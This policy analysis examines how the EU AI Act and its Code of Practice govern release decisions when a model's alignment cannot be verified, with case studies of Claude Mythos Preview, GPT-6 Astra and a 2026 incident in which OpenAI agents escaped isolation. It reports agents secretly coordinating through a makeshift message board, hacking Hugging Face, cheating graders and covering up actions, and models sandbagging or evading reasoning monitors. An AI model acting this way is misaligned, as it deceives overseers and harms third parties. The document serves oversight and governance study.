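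The provider's risk tiers limit this drift, as long as the provider does not change them. Each model in the chain has to meet the criteria, and a model that crosses into a higher tier has to meet that tier's conditions. Within a tier, however, the risk could rise considerably without any single step looking material. Comparing each model with the first one, as well as with the one before it, would reveal the drift.

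A model can also lose its status as a reference, for instance if new evidence suggests that it was misaligned all along. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped. Measure 4.2 still applies during those six months, so the provider can't keep selling a model whose risks it no longer finds acceptable.

### Who decides inside the company

Measure 4.2 doesn't specify who in the company makes the finding. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles and requires the provider to assign them. It also describes one way to do so, and the Code presumes that a provider has met the requirement if it follows this arrangement, adapted to its risks.

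| Role | Task | Who holds it in the Code's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to incidents | Executives who also run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Support and check risk management, including by conducting risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
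| Assurance | Advise the board on whether risk management is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit |

None of these roles expressly includes deciding whether to release a model. The Code's glossary includes the acceptance determination in risk assessment. Conducting risk assessments is part of the chief risk officer's role, which suggests that this officer makes the determination. But the executives who own the risks also manage the assessment process, and one of them may be the head of product, who has the most to lose from a decision not to release.

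A chief risk officer who makes the finding could hold up a launch. If the officer only advises the head of product, the head of product could overrule any objection, unless the provider's own rules prevent this. At Anthropic, the chief executive, who also runs the business, decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis published in October 2026, focuses on how responsibilities are divided because it considers this the area most in need of clarification. It also compares the Code with best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a detailed checklist.

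One principle it uses is *effet utile*, under which lawyers prefer the interpretation that makes a rule effective. This principle would support having someone who does not run the product decide whether the rule against proceeding applies, because the rule achieves little if the executive who wants to proceed makes that decision.

Commitment 8 also requires a "healthy risk culture" and adequate staff, money, information and computing power for the people in these roles. Signs of such a culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and staff who can challenge decisions about risk. These provisions could make an honest refusal more likely, but they don't give anyone a veto.

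### Development and internal use

A model can cause a loss of control without reaching a customer, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successors, so it matters whether Measure 4.2 applies to models that stay inside the company. Its broad wording covers development and use as well as release, and the glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or others. The underlying duty in Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, also covers risks from development and use.

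AI Frontiers concludes that the Code does not cover models a company uses only internally, because the AI Act regulates only models on the EU market. It calls this a crucial gap for loss-of-control risk.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider whether the model will eventually be released. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) distinguishes a provider's duties before it releases a model that the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers models that are never released. It cites Measure 4.2 as an example of those duties. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and a signatory that did the same today would have duties during those months.

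Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers models that a provider keeps in-house. The main argument against coverage, as Apollo Research explains, is that the Act applies to general-purpose models when a provider places them on the market. The broader phrase "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU, applies only to AI systems.

The reply relies on recital 97 of the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A company that gives its engineers in the EU an internal coding agent might therefore have placed the underlying model on the market. It is less clear whether the same is true if all the engineers work in California, although Pistillo also examines an argument based on whether the system's output is used in the EU.

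Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission's later summary of its guidelines does not repeat that point, and says only that internal use counts if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

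Another exception covers models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo argues that this exception is narrow and excludes research aimed at products. He compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific only if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. By that analogy, a model that does much of a company's engineering would hardly qualify for the exception.

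Measure 4.2 is also hard to apply to development. Taken literally, it would forbid a provider to develop a model before finding its risks acceptable, but the provider needs a partly developed model to test. Measure 1.2 requires the full assessment only before release and in certain later situations. During training, the provider runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance and does a full assessment if the results warrant one. The most workable reading is that if the provider doesn't find the risks acceptable after such a full assessment, it must stop developing the model, except for work that makes the model safer.

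The remedies in Measure 4.2 include keeping a model off the market and withdrawing it, but not pausing a training run or ending internal use. The provider must take whatever measures are appropriate, which could include these last two, but it has to decide for itself whether they are needed.

A provider that withholds a model because it cannot verify the model's alignment may therefore keep using it for its own research. If the Act doesn't cover models that are never released, permanently withholding the model could even put it outside the Code's scope while the company uses it to develop its next models. Under the Commission's 2024 interpretation, the provider would probably still have to find the internal use acceptable, at least if it took place in the EU.

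## Release decisions so far

No provider has publicly refused to release a finished model because it could not verify the model's alignment. Providers have restricted or delayed several models since the Code came out, but mainly because of what the models could do in cyberattacks.

The public record is incomplete. Providers give their formal acceptance determinations to the AI Office in Model Reports. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on risk reports and on system cards, in which companies describe a new model's tests and safeguards.

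### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic published the system card and announced that only selected organisations would get access.

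Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by nearly every available measure. But early internal versions had taken reckless actions and sometimes covered them up. Anthropic discovered problems in its safety processes only after staff had started using the model.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models. A better-aligned model can still pose more risk if it is also more capable. If it misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but each failure does five times as much damage, the expected harm is 2.5 times as great.

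Anthropic acknowledged that, without further progress, its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic misbehaviour by much more advanced models. Three days after publishing its risk assessment, it also clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. The limited test weakens the argument that monitoring would contain a misaligned model, because a model could look for gaps between the components.

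Anthropic withheld the model from the public largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help, not because of doubts about its alignment. Anthropic's partners may use it only for cybersecurity, so that they can fix such flaws before attackers find them. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, it was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a company initially withheld from the public altogether.

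In a footnote, Anthropic states that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes two readings of this, that the policy failed to stop a dangerous model or that the model passed a demanding assessment. Neither quite fits, because the assessment under the policy did not cover Anthropic's main reason for withholding the model, the risk of cyberattacks by users. It covered chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research. The Code requires a risk tier for cyberattacks, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's tier played any part in the decision.

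### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be working in isolation broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to Internal Model 1, a research model the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes as OpenAI's flagship, played a smaller part.

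The problem began in May, during training. Many of the agents had no internet access and were not allowed to communicate, but they discovered they could leave files for one another in a shared service for installing software. They turned it into a message board, and by the end of the month they had also found a way to reach the internet through it. One internal team noticed some of this activity, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know about the message board or realise how significant it was.

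In early July, the agents overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and then restarted its cybersecurity tests. The agents had a new board running by 8 July.

The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that were stuck began to search other companies' systems for answers. On 10 July, one found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online. Over the next two days, agents exploited previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and collect more credentials. They then gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July.

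Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found them. Some agents recognised that the activity was unethical and refused to take part, while others hesitated but continued after another agent told them to go ahead.

OpenAI investigated and found that training had reinforced similar forms of cheating. It had also run the tests without several of the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

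After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1, delayed training runs, strengthened the isolation of its test environments and expanded its monitoring. The incident did not affect the availability of OpenAI's products, so Sol apparently stayed on the market.

Anthropic and Meta reportedly had problems similar to OpenAI's. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

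### Whether OpenAI had to reassess GPT-5.6 Sol

When something materially undermines a provider's reasons for accepting a model, the provider must repeat the full assessment and update its Model Report. Examples in Measure 7.6 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) include serious incidents and near misses "involving the model or a similar model".

Internal Model 1 probably had no Model Report to update, because OpenAI never placed it on the market. Lawyers and policy experts disagree about how far the AI Act covers such models. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters cites an exemption for pre-market testing. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the incident, but that similar incidents in future might not have to be reported.

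That dispute doesn't affect the answer for Sol, because OpenAI was already selling the model. Sol agents had reproduced one of the exploits and copied private Hugging Face data into a public dataset. Internal Model 1 was also comparable to Sol in scale, which makes it a plausible "similar model".

OpenAI could reply that the incident did not undermine its reasons for accepting Sol. It found that the instructions and software surrounding the model in ChatGPT can reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also believes the safeguards it had for customers at the time would have prevented the incident.

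Those findings may be good reasons for accepting Sol again, but OpenAI could reach them only by reassessing the model. They also provide little evidence about the version that OpenAI used internally with fewer safeguards, although Measure 4.2 covers a provider's internal use of a model as well as its release. OpenAI should therefore have reopened the determination. It may have done so without the public knowing, because updates go only to the AI Office, but its published accounts of the incident don't mention an update.

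The duty to update may have arisen before the break-in. Unauthorised internet access by a similar model in late May could count as a near miss, and one team at OpenAI knew about it. But Measure 7.6 requires an update only within "a reasonable amount of time" after the provider becomes aware of the grounds for it.

Under the measure, the similar model can also belong to a different provider. If an incident at OpenAI shows that a common testing method misses dangerous behaviour, other providers that rely on that method may have to reassess their own models.

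### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model behaved better than Sol in most tests but was harder to monitor.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to work around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
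| Attacks on a planted target during extremely hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |
| Written signs of evaluation awareness in those coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Success at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, at medium length | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate underperformance caught by a monitor that reads the reasoning, after the model is told to evade it | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

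OpenAI was "confident in still deploying" Astra despite the loss of monitorability because the model adhered more closely to safety restrictions. The company regards alignment as the main protection against misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer.

This reasoning compares Astra with its predecessor, Sol. Sol had just taken part in a break-in at another company, so a model could be considerably better aligned than Sol and still not be safe enough. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and below High for self-improvement. All three ratings concern the model's capabilities, not how likely it is to be misaligned.

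The comparison is also uncertain, since Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised more of the tests. Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version over three days, found written signs of evaluation awareness in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning effort the model used. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

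OpenAI built several of the tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned to pass them. When OpenAI left out the coding tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. But this filter would miss tasks in which a model recognized the test without saying so.

In the coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor never flagged Astra for its most severe category, actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The formula from the section on estimating risk gives a rough upper bound of 6 such actions per 100,000 tasks when the 9.6 percent of tasks with signs of awareness are treated as uninformative. The bound would be higher if the monitor missed some of these actions, which is plausible because it relied on the model's written reasoning.

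The UK's AI Security Institute got less favourable results. In simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, Astra took malicious actions such as trying to slip harmful code into outside software projects. It went beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. These runs are also uncertain evidence, because Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated and might attack only when it believes it can do no real harm.

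Monitors with access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better, catching every attack on the planted target and nearly all attempted sabotage of OpenAI's code. They were much worse at detecting deliberately poor work, which can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI admits that it probably could not catch this reliably. The news site Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, saying he is "very worried" that Astra is already doing this on safety tasks it dislikes. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that the combination of better apparent behaviour and a greater ability to hide bad behaviour is frightening.

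OpenAI announced something that resembles a criterion for refusing to release a model. It wrote that it would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Such a rule could block the release of a model whose alignment OpenAI could not verify, even if the model passed every test. But OpenAI did not state the limit, and it had already released a model that was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor.

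### Known delays and restrictions

Five cases between April and August 2026 came closest to a refusal.

| Case | What the company did | Main reason | What led to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Gave access only to selected partners | Misuse in cyberattacks | Anthropic's judgement, not its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Internal Model 1, July 2026 | Quarantined the weights | Misaligned behaviour and security | OpenAI's response to the incident |
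| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Delayed the model, then released it with limits on advanced cyber work | Cyber capabilities, including harmful actions by the model itself | The Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release, summer 2026 | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Security and monitoring | The incident and early evidence about Astra |
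| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, August 2026 | Put the run on hold | Partly a lack of evidence of alignment | New requirements that go beyond the existing framework |

Astra is the clearest case of a company's own criteria delaying a model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level and released the model less than four weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said from the start that it would eventually release Astra.

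The decision to hold the largest training run came closer to a refusal on alignment grounds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The company therefore treated a lack of evidence as a reason to wait, as the cautious reading of the safety margin requires. But it postponed further training rather than rejecting a finished product, and it didn't say how much evidence would be enough. The run was still on hold on 26 August.

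Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards already prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might call for such a pause. Anthropic announced a voluntary delay in November, as Lotz reported, but this too concerned the training of its next model, not a release.

### Why there may have been no refusals

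The absence of announced refusals to release a model could mean that providers' criteria are weak, that the models were acceptable, or that providers held back unacceptable models without saying so.

It is hard to judge providers' criteria from the number of refusals without some idea of how many models should have failed. Suppose providers had made 20 release decisions and refused none. If one such model in five would fail sound criteria, the chance of no refusals under those criteria would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, so the lack of refusals would strongly suggest that the providers' criteria were too weak. If only one in 20 would fail, the chance would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, and the lack of refusals would be unremarkable.

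Providers' responses to bad news are more informative. OpenAI released Astra although monitoring had become less reliable and signs of evaluation awareness had become more common. Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low" during 2026, but the company had never said which rating would be too high. These cases suggest that the criteria for alignment are weak, or at least that they rely almost entirely on the judgement of the people applying them.

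Anthropic has checked its alignment tests on deliberately misaligned models. A provider could check its criteria in a similar way, by putting such a model through its release process without telling the reviewers. Internal Model 1 would be a good candidate, if OpenAI could test it safely. If the reviewers accepted the model, the tests or the criteria would be too weak. If they rejected it, the provider would know that its process can stop a model on alignment grounds, although a model that hides its misalignment better might still pass.

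Providers or outside researchers could retest released models as methods improve, to check whether the models really were acceptable. OpenAI has done this to some extent with Sol, which it had already accepted for release. In the planted-target test, which OpenAI developed after the Hugging Face incident, Sol attacked the target in more than half of the runs. This doesn't prove that releasing Sol was a mistake, because OpenAI had deliberately chosen the hardest tasks and removed the production safeguards. But if new tests kept finding serious problems that the original assessments had missed, it would become hard to believe that the models had been acceptable. A long record of safe use would suggest that they had been, though it would be only weak evidence about the risk of loss of control.

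Providers may also have decided against releasing models without announcing it. The public knows about Internal Model 1 only because its agents broke into another company. A provider can also reject an early version without disclosing it, then keep training the model until it passes. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely, and outsiders might never learn of a version that failed.

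A provider's records could show whether alignment tests have ever stopped a model. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and the AI Office can ask for this information. A list of the versions that failed, with the test results and what the provider changed afterwards, would also show whether the provider had fixed the problem or repeated the tests until the model passed.

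## Outside checks: independent evaluators and the AI Office

The AI Office and independent evaluators appointed by the provider can examine the provider's acceptance determination. The provider can release a model without the agreement of either, but both can make a weak determination harder to defend.

### Evaluators who advise but cannot refuse

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests. These evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models and adequate information security. The glossary defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. This does not expressly forbid a provider from paying its evaluators, but an organisation that earned most of its income from one provider would be unlikely to qualify.

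A provider can do without outside evaluators in two situations:

- The model qualifies for the shorter route because it is at least as safe as an earlier one.
- The provider searched early, for example through a public call that stayed open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

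It is reasonable to exempt providers that search for an independent evaluator and find none, since few organisations can test the most advanced models for loss of control. But the provider sets the terms, and it may find nobody if it offers too little time or insists on strict secrecy. The provider has to justify its use of the exemption to the AI Office, which could ask what terms it offered.

Evaluators must receive adequate access, information and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra over three days. An evaluator can quickly run tests it has already built, but three days leave little time to follow up on a surprising result. No particular evaluator has a right to take part. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before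 release. The Code allows this if other qualified evaluators do the work.

The evaluators' findings inform the provider's decision but do not bind it. The provider must tell the AI Office whether and how the findings influenced its decision, and pass on any available reports, subject to confidentiality. Under the Code, a provider can receive an inconclusive result, as OpenAI did from Apollo, and still find the risk acceptable. But the AI Office can compare the evaluator's conclusion with the provider's and ask why the provider was more confident.

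Evaluators have more freedom after release. Unless the model qualifies for the shorter route, the provider must give a suitable number of them free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider normally can't delay them from publishing their findings by more than 30 business days. A critical evaluator can therefore warn the public, but only after the model has been released.

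The AI Office is working on stricter expectations for evaluators. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It also plans a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", which the European Commission's *Call for participants* describes as giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

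Embedded evaluators could help with models that recognise tests, because they could study how a model behaves in the company's daily work. They might also learn about earlier versions that failed. They still couldn't verify a model's alignment if no available method can do so. The AI Office's listed questions for the workshop cover qualifications, access and publication, but not whether evaluators should be able to stop a release.

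### When the AI Office sees the justification

The provider explains its decision to the AI Office in the Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether anyone outside the company contributed to that decision.

Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the report by the time the provider places the model on the market. The Code sets no waiting period and requires no approval, so the provider could submit the report on launch day.

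The full report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the detailed test results and the evaluators' reports. For up to three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have the provider's argument that its model is safe but not the evidence to check it. This gap is serious when alignment is in doubt, because the argument depends on how good the tests were.

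The full report contains much more, including all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show whether a test looks artificial, but will rarely reveal an uncommon failure. If the model seriously misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts, five random samples have about a 0.5 percent chance of including such a case. The AI Office would need about 3,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. It can ask for more samples, and the provider must include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

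The AI Office sees the acceptance criteria sooner, because the deadlines for the Framework give it at least a week to read them before release. If a provider already has a Framework, the AI Office may have had the criteria for months. It could therefore object to lenient criteria before anyone applies them to the next model.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office.

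| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request serves to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | The information from the provider is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks |
| 93 | Request mitigations, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; mitigations also require an evaluation that raised serious concern |
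| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules or failed to comply with a request |

Information requests are the easiest power to use. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows requests for a provider's Article 55 documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The AI Office could ask, for example, how many deliberately misaligned models a provider's tests had detected.

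The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how such evaluations work, the Commission can demand as much access as the provider's employees have, including to the model's weights. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would track what the Commission's evaluators do.

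With a model's weights, the AI Office could repeat Anthropic's experiment of suppressing the internal signs that a model recognises a test. If nobody has the scientific means to establish that a model is aligned, the Office couldn't do so either, but it could find out whether the provider's evidence was as strong as the provider believed.

The Commission may have trouble finding experts for this work. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The people with the most experience testing advanced models will often have had such contracts.

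### Who has to prove what

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine.

The first item on that list omits Article 55, which covers systemic risk, so the AI Office can't use that item to make a provider rewrite its acceptance criteria. The Office could request mitigations instead, but only after its own evaluation had raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

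Under the Code, a provider that can't tell whether its model is safe must not proceed. But if it proceeds anyway, the burden of proof partly shifts to the AI Office, which has to substantiate a concern before it can request mitigations. Uncertainty about the model's alignment can make that harder.

The AI Office might meet this condition without proving that the model is misaligned. If the Office showed that the provider's tests missed 19 of 20 misaligned models and that the monitoring was easy to evade, it would have a well-founded concern about the risk, even if the model had not misbehaved. The provider would respond that this concern is about its tests rather than its model.

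Restricting or withdrawing a model doesn't expressly require an evaluation. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes these measures as ways to enforce the obligations in general, which supports using them for breaches of Article 55. But a provider could argue that if the Commission needs evidence of serious concern to request mitigations, it needs at least as much to take a model off the market.

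The Commission can also fine a provider for infringing Article 55 itself. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have at least 21 days to respond in writing to the preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Whether the Commission can act before release

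*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act neither provide for this nor expressly exclude it.

The main argument against such a power is again that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a strict reading, the Commission cannot evaluate a model under Article 92 until it is released.

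Article 55 requires providers to address risks from a model's development, a duty that would be much weaker if the AI Office could examine a model only after its release. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) explains that providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Act therefore already applies in some ways before release. Building a model into a company's own internal tools may also count as placing it on the market.

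The clearest text is in the implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Article 5(3) allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it finds that an infringement is likely at first sight.

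A provider could challenge this provision in court by arguing that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislators did not grant. The AI Act authorises the Commission to lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, but Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim bans. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability and that the regulation only specifies how to do so in an emergency.

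The press report is therefore too definite about evaluations, but the Commission has a written power to block a release in an emergency. Using that power would be difficult because the AI Office may not receive the provider's justification until launch day. The Office would have to learn of the problem earlier, for instance from discussions with the provider or from a whistleblower.

The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the Commission depended on cooperation before its powers began in August. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the model to selected partners, but that the Commission still had no access in May after several meetings. A spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it received access, if needed, once those powers began.

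### How the AI Office could reject a provider's criteria

The Code is voluntary, so the Commission can't fine a provider merely for breaking it. It would have to show a breach of the Act, and the argument could run as follows:

1. The provider relies on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with Article 55.
2. Measure 4.1 requires appropriate risk tiers, a justification of how their use ensures acceptable risk, and an appropriate safety margin.
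3. The provider's criteria or its determination fail at least one of these requirements.
4. The provider has therefore not followed the Code and can't use it to demonstrate compliance.
5. It has no other adequate way to show that it has assessed and mitigated the risk, so it has infringed Article 55.

The dispute would mostly be about the third step. Suppose the provider uses the lenient criteria described earlier, under which a model is acceptable if the best available tests find no sign of misalignment, and suppose its tests detect only 1 in 20 misaligned models.

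| Objection | What the AI Office would argue | What the provider would answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tiers are not appropriate | They can't serve their purpose, because they admit nearly every misaligned model | The Code leaves the choice of tiers to the provider |
| The criteria are not justified | The Framework doesn't explain why passing weak tests ensures acceptable risk | The Code sets no standard for how strong a justification must be |
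| The safety margin is too small | The provider knew that the model might recognise tests but barely discounted the results | It took this into account and judged the effect to be small |

The objection about justification is the most promising, because the AI Office could use the provider's own figures and wouldn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the provider initially put the chance of misalignment at 10 percent, passing such weak tests would barely lower it. The provider would then have to defend a chance of more than 9 percent as acceptable or explain what else would prevent a disaster.

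The provider's best defence is that all three drafts required a tier for intolerable or unacceptable risk, and the final Code does not. The provider could argue that the AI Office was trying to restore a limit the drafters had removed, and that it would be unfair to fine a company for exceeding a limit nobody had set. It could add that it wasn't negligent, since it had used state-of-the-art methods and the AI Office had known its criteria for months without objecting.

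This defence works well if the AI Office claims only that the risk is too high. It is weaker if the AI Office claims that the provider's reasoning doesn't support its conclusion, since the final Code kept the duty to justify the criteria and made it more demanding. The AI Office could also weaken the point about negligence by objecting in writing before the next release, or it could publish guidance, which signatories have agreed to follow when they interpret the Code.

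The AI Office would probably win against a provider that had given almost no reasons. It would find it much harder to win against a provider with detailed but optimistic reasons, because nobody can measure the likelihood in dispute. Even if the Office won, the provider might respond only by writing a better justification. To take the model off the market, the Commission would still have to show that doing so was necessary and appropriate.

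### Providers that have not signed

Providers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, have the same duties under Article 55 but are not bound by Measure 4.1. The European Commission expects them to explain how their own measures ensure compliance, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and access.

A non-signatory without acceptance criteria would therefore have to explain what it uses instead. The AI Office couldn't cite Measure 4.1 against it, and would have to argue directly from Article 55, which never mentions acceptable risk. Signatories can also withdraw from the Code at any time, for example if they dislike the AI Office's interpretation of Measure 4.1.

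Signing the Code and adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act either. By contrast, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply, as far as the standard covers its obligations, under Article 55(2), which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces. Still, the AI Office would find it awkward to rule that a provider had met every requirement of Measure 4.1 but breached Article 55, because the Commission has endorsed the Code.

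### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses a provider's practices and suggests improvements. The dialogues began before August 2026. The Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

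The questions providers have received about Article 55 and their incidents could easily extend to acceptance criteria, since the criteria are part of how signatories claim to comply. But none of these steps is a public decision that a provider's criteria were inadequate. If the AI Office has persuaded a provider to tighten its criteria in a dialogue, the public may never find out.

The AI Office has few people for this work. In July, Stan reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code had called for 100 in the AI safety unit, and expected the Code to cover 5 to 15 providers. With 36 staff, there are between two and seven people per provider, and each provider may release several models a year. Reading one Model Report closely enough to challenge its assumptions could occupy that many people for weeks.

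### Making providers' choices comparable

The AI Office could review criteria more easily if it could compare them across providers. GovAI finds that comparison is difficult even for biological risk, because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also finds that evaluations cover special arrangements, such as trusted-access programmes, less consistently, and that outsiders have limited insight into how providers respond to worrying results.

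GovAI's recommendations include using a standard format to report how much a model helps with biological tasks, and stating in advance how to respond when a model reaches each capability threshold. Reporting on loss of control would probably be harder to standardize. Researchers can compare how well people complete a biological task with and without a model, but they have no equally direct measure of whether a model would turn against its overseers.

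Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where a provider has to make a judgement that science can't settle. Providers would state what they had chosen at each point and why. The AI Office could see which providers were consistent outliers and challenge them, but it would not prescribe the choices.

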